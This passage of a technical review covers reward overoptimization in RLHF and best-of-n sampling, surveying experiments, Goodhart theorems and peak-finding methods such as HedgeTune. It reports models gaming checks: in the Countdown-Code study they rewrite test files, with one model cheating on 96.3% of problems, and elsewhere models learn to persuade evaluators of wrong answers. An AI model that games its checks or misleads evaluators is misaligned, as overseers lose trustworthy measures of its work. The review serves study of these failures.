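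Some of this unevenness is due to chance, since the table follows a single set of draws. Averaging over many sets would smooth the curve, but the peak would still differ between prompts. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the answer the proxy ranks highest for each prompt. True reward may never decline much if that answer is good, but it may start to decline early if the answer is bad.

An average peak may therefore fit few prompts. Suppose half of all prompts follow the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 1/2, so they peak at d = 1, or about 6 samples. The other half have α = 1 and β = 1/6, so they peak at d = 3, or about 22,000 samples. The average curve has α = 1 and β = 1/3 and peaks at d = 1.5, or about 25 samples, where no individual prompt peaks. Stopping there gives each half only 75% of its possible gain, and the average curve doesn't show this loss.

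With best-of-n, a developer who could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could use a different n for each. Training doesn't allow this, because it produces one policy for all prompts, and what the policy learns on one prompt affects the others. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to find the programming problems where a hack most encouraged hacking on other problems, and these were not simply the problems with the most hacks. They also chose four orderings of the problems that the simulator predicted would delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began almost twice as late, on average, with these orderings as with four ordinary orderings of the same problems.

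## Experiments with human judges and checkable answers

In most experiments so far, the judge is a language model that may share the proxy's mistakes. Human judges and checked answers are more independent of the proxy. In experiments that use them, true reward still often rises and then falls, but some show no decline, and in others the decline is too small to measure reliably.

### Summaries judged by people

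Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure how true reward changes as a proxy is optimized in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues did so with a gold model. They trained policies with PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varied the KL penalty β, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The human-written summaries have an average reward-model score of 0, so a policy's scores also give a predicted win rate against them.

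Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization continued, the actual win rate fell behind the predicted one. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so labelers liked the summaries less as the predicted win rate rose.

A sweep over the KL penalty β locates such a peak only coarsely, because the KL grows quickly as β falls. Three policies trained against this reward model reached a KL of 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05.

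The final policies were trained against later reward models with about 38% more comparisons. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy was at 18 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was at 14. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. So a policy can go well past the 10 nats that OpenAI gave as typical for summarization and still write good summaries, although it may not be at its peak.

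The team also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples (6.6 nats) against several reward models and against ROUGE, a standard measure of a summary's overlap with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE as the proxy than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the original supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those summaries.

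Human preference isn't a perfect measure of quality either. The optimized policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced their win rates by about 5 percentage points.

### Noisy labels and consistent labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human labels with two simulated versions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter general instruction-following model and collected preferences on 10,000 instructions. They then optimized with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n outputs. They measured quality by win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. Each kind of judge both labeled the training data and judged the results.

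| Source of training labels | Variance of the labels | Did the win rate decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

The variance is how often a single label differs from the majority of three others. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, so its agreement rate did not show that its curve would have a different shape. A developer who relied on the prompt would have greatly overestimated how long optimization could safely continue.

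Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which policies then overoptimize sooner. In their tests, randomly flipping labels seemed enough by itself to cause a decline. Flipping a quarter of the labels makes a 60–40 preference look like 55–45, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw gold reward fall. Consistent labels more likely delay the peak than remove it, and the GPT-4 curve might have turned downward under stronger optimization.

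The simulation also overstated how much PPO had helped. According to the simulated judges, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people judged the best PPO policy from the simulation, it won 43% of comparisons, while the model it started from won 44%. Policies trained on the GPT-4 labels won 50%, and those trained on human labels won 55%. The simulation still ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did, so it seems more useful for choosing a method than for choosing a stopping point.

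### How many human labels a shallow peak requires

The human results for best-of-n show how hard it is to detect a shallow peak. Best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The initial model won 44.3%. Treating the best-of-16 and best-of-1,024 win rates as equal, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula puts the peak halfway between them in d, at d = 1.9, or about 100 samples. The peak would be only about 0.6 points higher than either measurement.

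A win rate near 50% measured with m comparisons has a standard error of √(0.25/m), and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(0.5/m). A gap g between the rates must be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. This takes 7.84/g² labels in total for the two policies.

Asking people to compare the two policies directly takes a quarter as many comparisons as measuring each against a baseline. If one policy beats the baseline 55% of the time and the other beats it 50% of the time, the first should beat the second about 55% of the time, under the preference model that reward models use. Direct comparison also avoids the noise of a second measurement. The costs below assume roughly 30 cents per comparison, which is what Dubois and colleagues paid.

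| Gap in win rate | Labels, each policy against a baseline | Labels, direct comparison | Cost of direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 780 | 200 | $60 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 780 | $240 |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 4,900 | $1,500 |
| 1 point | 78,000 | 20,000 | $5,900 |
| 0.6 points | 220,000 | 54,000 | $16,000 |

Confirming a peak takes about twice as many labels, because the developer must show that quality is lower on both sides of it. Few developers would pay $32,000 to find a peak worth 0.6 points, and they lose little by missing it. Large drops in quality do real harm, but developers can detect them with a few hundred labels.

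But very small tests can mislead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on the author's own training runs, describes a 36-example evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it to 500 examples. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 8 points with 36 examples and about 2 points with 500.

New comparisons are usually a better use of money than repeated labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If agreement is a fair measure of accuracy, each comparison carries about 50% more information but costs three times as much. The team usually collected one label per comparison. In most batches, they also had labelers compare a fixed model's summaries with human-written ones to detect changes in labelers' standards over time.

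Human judges are also too slow to follow a training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses GPT-4o to compare checkpoints, citing the time and expense of human evaluation, but this brings back the problem of using a model as the judge.

### When human approval is itself a proxy

More labels don't help if people approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares human approval with correctness on question-answering and programming tasks. Training on an imperfect reward taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. A second version, trained directly on correctness, gave more correct answers in an evaluation of 160 questions, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves as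 unsure.

Approval and correctness can therefore peak at different points, and a developer who stops optimizing where human ratings are highest may stop too late. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people want from a model.

### Best-of-n on mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a 6-billion-parameter model and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a verifier of the same size on these solutions to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each of about 1,000 test problems, they selected the solution that the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

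The share of problems solved rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. By the usual formula, 400 samples correspond to 5.0 nats, or d = 2.2. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

The exact position of this peak is uncertain. A solve rate measured on 1,000 problems has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, although the errors partly cancel when the same problems and samples are used at different n. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts a very flat curve near the peak. If the peak is at 400 samples, using 3,200 would lose only 4% of the gain. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples because this gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

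They also let several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that one overrated solution mattered less. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

Accuracy on the same benchmark can fall much more steeply with a different proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used an off-the-shelf reward model, and accuracy dropped from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512.

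In other experiments, accuracy doesn't fall. *LEDOM* (2025) scores solutions with a language model that reads text backward. Accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 64. Sixty-four candidates may be too few to reach a peak. The method also selects among partial solutions at each step, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Cobbe and colleagues.

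### Why pass/fail checks often give a plateau

A check that only passes or fails an answer behaves differently from a score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes this case. Let p be the share of samples that are correct, a the probability that the check passes a wrong answer, and b the probability that it fails a correct one. Among the answers that pass, the share that are correct is

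p(1 − b) / [ p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a ]

With p = 0.3 and a = b = 0.1, this is 79%. Accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to 78% with ten, then levels off just below 79%. More samples make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but they don't improve the choice among passing answers, because the check can't rank them. When a verifier ranks answers by score, a large search can find the wrong answers that it overrates most.

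*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that selection with reward models also plateaus well below the share of problems with at least one correct sample. It confirms on three programming benchmarks that the rate at which tests pass wrong programs is related to the accuracy of the model that wrote the programs. The height of the plateau therefore depends on the model as well as the tests.

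True reward again has a peak if accepting a wrong answer does harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a model that keeps writing programs until one passes ordinary unit tests, and uses stricter tests to determine whether that program is correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if computation was free. When the penalty for a wrong program was ten times the reward for a correct one, almost every model did best by making no attempts.

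This is probably because later attempts go mostly to hard problems. If a model solves a hard problem 2% of the time, and the tests pass all correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, only about 17% of the programs that pass will be correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, each new attempt on that problem lowers the expected value. The best number of samples can therefore drop from unlimited to zero when the developer assigns a larger penalty to errors, even if the model and the tests stay the same.

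### Reinforcement learning on checked tasks

Reinforcement learning can make a flawed check much less reliable, because training changes how often the policy produces answers that exploit the flaw. But exploitation doesn't always lower true reward. *X-Coder* (2026) examines 700 programs from a trained coding model and finds suspicious patterns in 60, mostly copied sample answers. Fifty-nine of these failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct algorithm, so exploitation contributed almost nothing to the benchmark score. The programs come from one point in training, so they don't show whether the score would later fall.

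*ViCo* (2026) reports a run in which a model learned to write code that reproduces charts. The researchers doubled the usual training length to 2,000 steps and had GPT-4o, which was separate from the training reward, score the charts. The reward and the GPT-4o score rose together, and the GPT-4o score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. That drop could be noise, and the judge is still a model rather than a person.

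Other runs got clearly worse. Verma describes one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy declined. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence of where the decline would begin in another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar conflict in a much larger model, where training against a reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking and could reduce performance on complex reasoning tasks.

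*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled test. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target by filling in one program file, while a second file contained the test. They could edit both files, so they could also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers rewarded the models mainly for passing and separately checked every solution against the original problem, which gave an exact measure of true reward that was not used in training.

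Only two of eight ready-made models learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the real task, even though the same exploit was available to them. A flaw in the proxy therefore doesn't guarantee that true reward will peak within a normal training run.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these passed by cheating. During later reinforcement learning, most of the larger models began to exploit the test within 100 steps. In some models, true reward stopped improving before cheating became dominant, while others stopped using correct methods they had already learned. One 7-billion-parameter model eventually cheated on 96.3% of problems, so it solved at most 3.7% correctly.

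This decline is far more abrupt than the smooth curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, so early measurements of true reward would have given little sign of the later decline.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The reinforcement learning task and reward were the same throughout. Cheating spread most slowly in all three models when the share was 5%. In one model, it eventually reached about 80% at every share, so the examples mainly affected how soon it spread. A stopping point measured on one copy of a model may therefore be too late for another copy fine-tuned on slightly different examples.

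## Mathematical results on when true reward has one peak, several or none

Simple models of the proxy's errors show when true reward peaks and falls, when it levels off and when it keeps rising.

### Independent normal noise gives no peak

The rate given earlier for regressional Goodhart follows from a short calculation. Let the proxy reward be S = X + Z, where the true reward X and the independent error Z are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances σ_X² and σ_Z². Among outputs with proxy score s, the density of true reward x is proportional to

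exp( −x² / 2σ_X² ) · exp( −(s − x)² / 2σ_Z² )

The first factor reflects how common a true reward of x is, and the second how common the error s − x is. The exponent is quadratic in x, so this is again a normal distribution, with its mean where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives x/σ_X² = (s − x)/σ_Z², and therefore

E[X | S = s] = ks, with k = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Z²)

The rate k is the same at every score, so it applies to any method that selects outputs only by proxy score. The table shows the gains under best-of-n, in standard deviations of true reward.

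| n | Proxy gain, σ_Z² = σ_X² | True gain | Proxy gain, σ_Z² = 9σ_X² | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

With the noisier proxy, 90% of the gain in score comes from noise, but drawing more samples never lowers true reward. For the best possible policy under a KL penalty, true reward rises in exact proportion to d, by σ_X√(2k) per unit. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, this would mean β = 0.

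Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that if the proxy's error is normally distributed and independent of true reward, average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises, whatever the distribution of true reward. The same holds for any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Laplace or logistic error. This condition can't be relaxed, because for every other error distribution they consider, there is a true reward with only two possible values whose average falls over part of the range of proxy scores.

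### Heavy tails bring true reward back down

An extreme proxy score can come from high true reward or a large error. Suppose true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer needs an error of s to reach the score s, while a correct answer needs an error of only s − 1. The share of correct answers among the highest scores depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

With normal noise, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one as s grows, so eventually almost all of the top-scoring answers are correct. With Laplace noise of scale b, the smaller error stays e^(1/b) times as common as the larger one, so the odds that a top-scoring answer is correct are e^(1/b) times the original odds. If half of all answers are correct and b = 1, accuracy levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed noise, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so an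 extreme score is almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and accuracy returns to 50%. Accuracy must therefore have a peak if best-of-n improved it at any smaller n.

Gui and colleagues calculated the n at which true reward peaks when half of all answers are correct and the noise follows Student's t distribution, whose tails get thinner as its parameter ν increases. The peak was at n = 5 for ν = 1, n = 11 for ν = 3 and n = 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the noise barely changed the n at which true reward peaked and mainly lowered its value there. In this model, a developer can't locate the peak from how noisy the proxy is on average.

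A peak can also lie beyond the largest n the developer tries. In simulations with ν = 30, where the noise is close to normal, true reward kept rising up to n = 512, the largest value tested, although it must eventually fall back.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law benign if optimizing the proxy stays useful, weak if it eventually becomes useless, and strong if it becomes harmful.

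### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely to protect against the reward model's errors when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. For any such proxy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

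The construction takes the outputs that score above a cutoff t, raises their total probability to c/t, and scales down the rest. These outputs score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the cutoff rises.

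For example, suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, which makes its average score 1.5. It writes an output that scores above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that does so 1% of the time has an average score of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

With a cutoff of one million and a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average score is the same and the KL is only 0.0003 nats. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, changing so few outputs moves its average by at most 0.00001. If the proxy were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL of 0.0003 nats could raise average proxy reward by at most 0.024 points.

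The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. An algorithm that learns from sampled outputs can't reinforce an output that appears once in 10¹⁸ draws, though it might reach such outputs gradually. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they think a fixed KL cap would probably leave true reward close to where it started. They reason that a policy at the cap can raise its proxy score further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip.

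If the error has a thin tail and is independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for every error that isn't heavy-tailed, but exponential tails are an exception. With Laplace noise and normally distributed true reward, proxy reward can grow without limit while true reward levels off.

They also proved similar results for a satisficer that accepts a random output above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the satisficer's true reward grows without limit if the error has a tail thinner than any exponential and true reward is unbounded. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward, the satisficer's true reward ends up the same as the reference policy's.

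Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, while the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats and gain only 0.026 points of average score. This small gain is reassuring about the exploit in the theorem, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

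### Errors that depend on true reward

If reward models have thin-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true reward. Outputs that the reward model overrates may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

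In their example of dependence, true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. Outputs whose true reward lies between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The error has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the outputs with errors, whose true reward can't exceed 1.

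The limit of true reward in this example is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach an extreme score. Even with simple normal errors, average true reward can rise, fall and rise again. Here it is about 0.9 among outputs with a proxy score of 1.7, drops to about 0.3 at a score of 4, and then climbs slowly toward 1.

Gui and colleagues found a general rule for cases where true reward is bounded and the proxy's errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on true reward. As n grows, true reward under best-of-n converges to the level at which the errors are most spread out, provided there is only one such level. So if the reward model is least consistent on bad outputs, heavy optimization selects bad outputs. In four of six such simulations, true reward peaked and then clearly fell by n = 512. The largest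 fall was nearly two standard deviations and left best-of-n worse than picking at random. In one of those four simulations, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

The advice about tails can reverse when the error depends on true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which the error tends to be larger when true reward is small. In this case, true reward falls toward zero as the proxy score rises, and it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. The tail of the error is therefore not enough to predict the shape of the curve.

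### How many peaks best-of-n can have

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so a single curve determines its results. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u of the proxy score. Since the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ over percentiles, its expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui and colleagues build on 2025 work by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, who claimed that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, and so falls into one of four regimes.

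| Regime | Expected true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The claim would be very useful to a developer, because any peak would be the only one. It also underlies HedgeTune, their method for finding the best n from a sample of true scores. But the claim is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Then

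V(n) = 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| n | 1 | 3 | 15 | 54 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

True reward peaks at n = 3, reaches its lowest point at n = 15 and then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped at the first peak would get less than half of what best-of-200 gives. Smoothing the jumps in Q slightly would not change this pattern.

The gap in the proof is in the count of sign changes. The slope of V(n) is an average of true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u, and this product changes sign at most once as u increases. Khalaf and colleagues conclude from a classical theorem that the slope also changes sign at most once as n increases. But the theorem requires the product to be the same function of u for every n, and the 1/n term makes it change with n.

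The missing condition is that Q itself must have at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. Their argument starts from the value of one more sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The new sample changes the result only if it beats the current best. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below percentile u and the new sample lies above it. Each small rise in Q at u adds to the expected gain from the new sample in proportion to this weight, and each small fall subtracts from it in the same proportion.

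Suppose Q rises up to percentile u* and falls after that. Increasing n by one multiplies the weight at each percentile u by u, so the weights above u* shrink by less than those below it. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they still do at every larger n. V(n) therefore has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help. True reward also has a single peak under the ideal KL-penalized policy if average true reward rises and then falls with proxy score, because the policy's weights e^(r/β) shift toward higher scores in a similar way as β falls. This result doesn't cover actual training, which can change what kind of output earns a given score.

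The four regimes are still a good description when Q has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues tell them apart by whether Q rises or falls at each end. The top end determines whether true reward eventually rises or falls, but the bottom end does not reliably show whether it rises or falls at first. For example, if Q rises over the bottom 5% of outputs and falls steadily over the other 95%, true reward declines from the first extra sample.

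Averaging over prompts can create several turning points even when the reward model isn't strange. Suppose that for half of all prompts the good outputs lie between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and for the other half they are the top 1%. True reward peaks early and then declines on the first half of prompts, and rises steadily on the second half. The average is exactly half of V(n) in the example above, so it has the same peak at 3 and low point at 15.

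No finite experiment can rule out that true reward will change direction under stronger optimization. Best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of outputs as ranked by the proxy, so a defect in a much smaller fraction has little effect. If the top 0.01% of outputs are worthless instead of perfect, the average true reward of best-of-100 falls by at most 1 percentage point, but that of best-of-10,000 falls by 63.

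### Catastrophe in large outcome spaces

All of these models specify how errors are distributed across outputs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how much information a designer must give a very capable agent before optimizing a proxy becomes safe. Their agent knows its environment, chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and is rewarded only for outcomes.

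They define catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot falling over and lying there. The second is the value that results when a capable agent optimizes a reward function unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second is much lower, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

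If the agent stays above the threshold τ, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · [ τ log₂(τ/q) + (1 − τ) log₂((1 − τ)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. Here q is the value of optimizing an unrelated reward function plus half its standard deviation, and a is the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, for the most attainable outcome and averaged over possible environments. The 1/a appears because the designer can't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must identify many of them.

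With τ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A label on a pair of outputs carries at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would fall short by a factor of almost eight. The argument depends heavily on a, since the bound is only 23 bits when a = 0.1. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that runs a company's software, the designer might have to specify millions or billions of terabytes.

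Those figures depend on the true rewards of different outcomes being independent, so that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. But reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that *a* stays just as small if all the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. An agent that runs a power grid can probably find some way to keep the lights on in almost any environment, even if each particular way is unlikely to be available.

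They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, those bits can specify a proxy that beats the uninformed baseline, if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behavior. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. If all uninformed policies are equally good in advance, which is the case Marklund and colleagues mostly have in mind, the two theorems together imply a peak. Value under such a proxy rises above the baseline with light optimization and ends below the safety threshold with unlimited optimization. The theorems don't show how many peaks there are or how much optimization it takes to reach the first one.

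*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, there is some proxy whose optimization is catastrophic. The paper notes that the proxy in its proof is not very natural, and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues likewise identifies a failure that developers can't rule out, without showing that it is likely.

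### Which assumptions a developer can check

The shape of Q is the easiest to check. A developer can draw a pool of outputs for each prompt, rank them by proxy score and measure true reward at each rank. Gui and colleagues proved that every turn in the best-of-n curve calculated from such a pool corresponds to a turn in the average true reward by rank. A pool of 32 outputs per prompt gives no evidence about n above 32, so a developer can't assume that a rising curve keeps rising beyond that point.

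They applied this check to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations clearly peaked and then declined. In that case, accuracy on short programming problems peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on the same problems from the start. One of these had 340 billion parameters and lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, so using a large reward model does not guarantee an improvement.

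When answers can be checked, a developer can also compare how often correct and wrong answers receive a very high score. If 30% of all answers are correct, and such a score is three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, then 56% of the answers with that score are correct. If it is half as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, 18% are. The ratio of these two rates reflects the combined effect of tails and dependence, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about either.

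Checking the tail of the errors separately is harder. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of low-quality outputs that score above a threshold s, as s increases. If errors are independent of true reward, the curve keeps getting steeper for normal noise, becomes a straight line for exponential tails and flattens for heavy tails. This plot requires true scores, and the spread of the proxy scores alone is a poor substitute. Gui and colleagues tested how well they could use different measurements to identify the cases where capping n helped on new data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on true reward among the top-scoring answers reached 0.98, while the spread of the top proxy scores reached only 0.36. The normal-looking scores that Kwa and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that true reward won't peak.

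A developer can remove the heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues' construction needs by passing the proxy score through a function that levels off, such as σ(z), so that the score is bounded. They warn that this can create new errors if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading agent. It also doesn't change any peak under best-of-n, because the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

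## Finding the peak with a sample of true scores

A developer with enough true scores can drop most of these assumptions and measure where the peak is instead of deriving it from a model of the proxy's errors. The scores can come from people, checked answers or a judge too expensive to run during optimization. The developer then needs to know how many scores the measurement takes and whether the measured peak holds on new prompts.

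### Solving for the best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced HedgeTune, a one-time calibration for best-of-n and similar methods. For best-of-n it has four steps:

1. Draw M outputs from the reference policy and give each one a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
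3. Treat n as a continuous number and estimate the slope of expected true reward at different values of n.
4. Find the n at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The slope comes from differentiating the earlier formula for V(n), the expected true reward of best-of-n:

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · uⁿ⁻¹ (1 + n log u) du

where Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. With a finite sample, the integral becomes a sum over the labeled outputs. The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 100, the change comes at the 99th percentile, so raising n slightly moves weight from outputs below the 99th percentile to outputs above it. At the peak, the gain from the top outputs exactly cancels the loss from the rest.

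In Khalaf and colleagues' simplest example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile. Under best-of-n sampling, expected true reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie at 68% of the highest possible true reward, compared with 19% for a single draw and 27% for best-of-100. HedgeTune finds this peak correctly.

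Percentiles have to be calculated separately for each prompt because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Khalaf and colleagues avoided this issue in their first experiment by using a single prompt. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy was a copy of those scores with the ranking of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of outputs reversed, depending on the version. True reward rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune marked the peak of each curve.

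The second experiment used proxies with more natural errors. It followed Coste and colleagues' design, with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each, and a gold model scored all 10 million responses. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of the labels flipped, and used four random seeds for each setup. In some runs true reward peaked and then declined, more visibly with noisy labels and less data. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In a few it fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose.

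Neither experiment shows how well a threshold works on prompts that weren't used to find it. Khalaf and colleagues describe no split between prompts for tuning and prompts for testing. In the second experiment they also say that ordinary hyperparameter search can find a good setting, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on HedgeTune's equation. It would have been easy to choose n on 400 of the prompts and measure true reward on the other 400. With so many gold scores, the average curve would probably have peaked at about the same n on similar prompts. Testing on separate prompts matters more for a developer with a few thousand labels, who could easily mistake a random bump for the peak.

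The equation can also return a low point instead of a peak, because the slope is zero at both. HedgeTune relies on the overly broad claim that true reward has at most one turning point. In the runs where true reward fell and then rose, solving the equation would return the worst n. A developer can avoid this error by using WebGPT's best-of-n formula to calculate the expected true reward at every n from the same scores, then choosing the n where it is highest.

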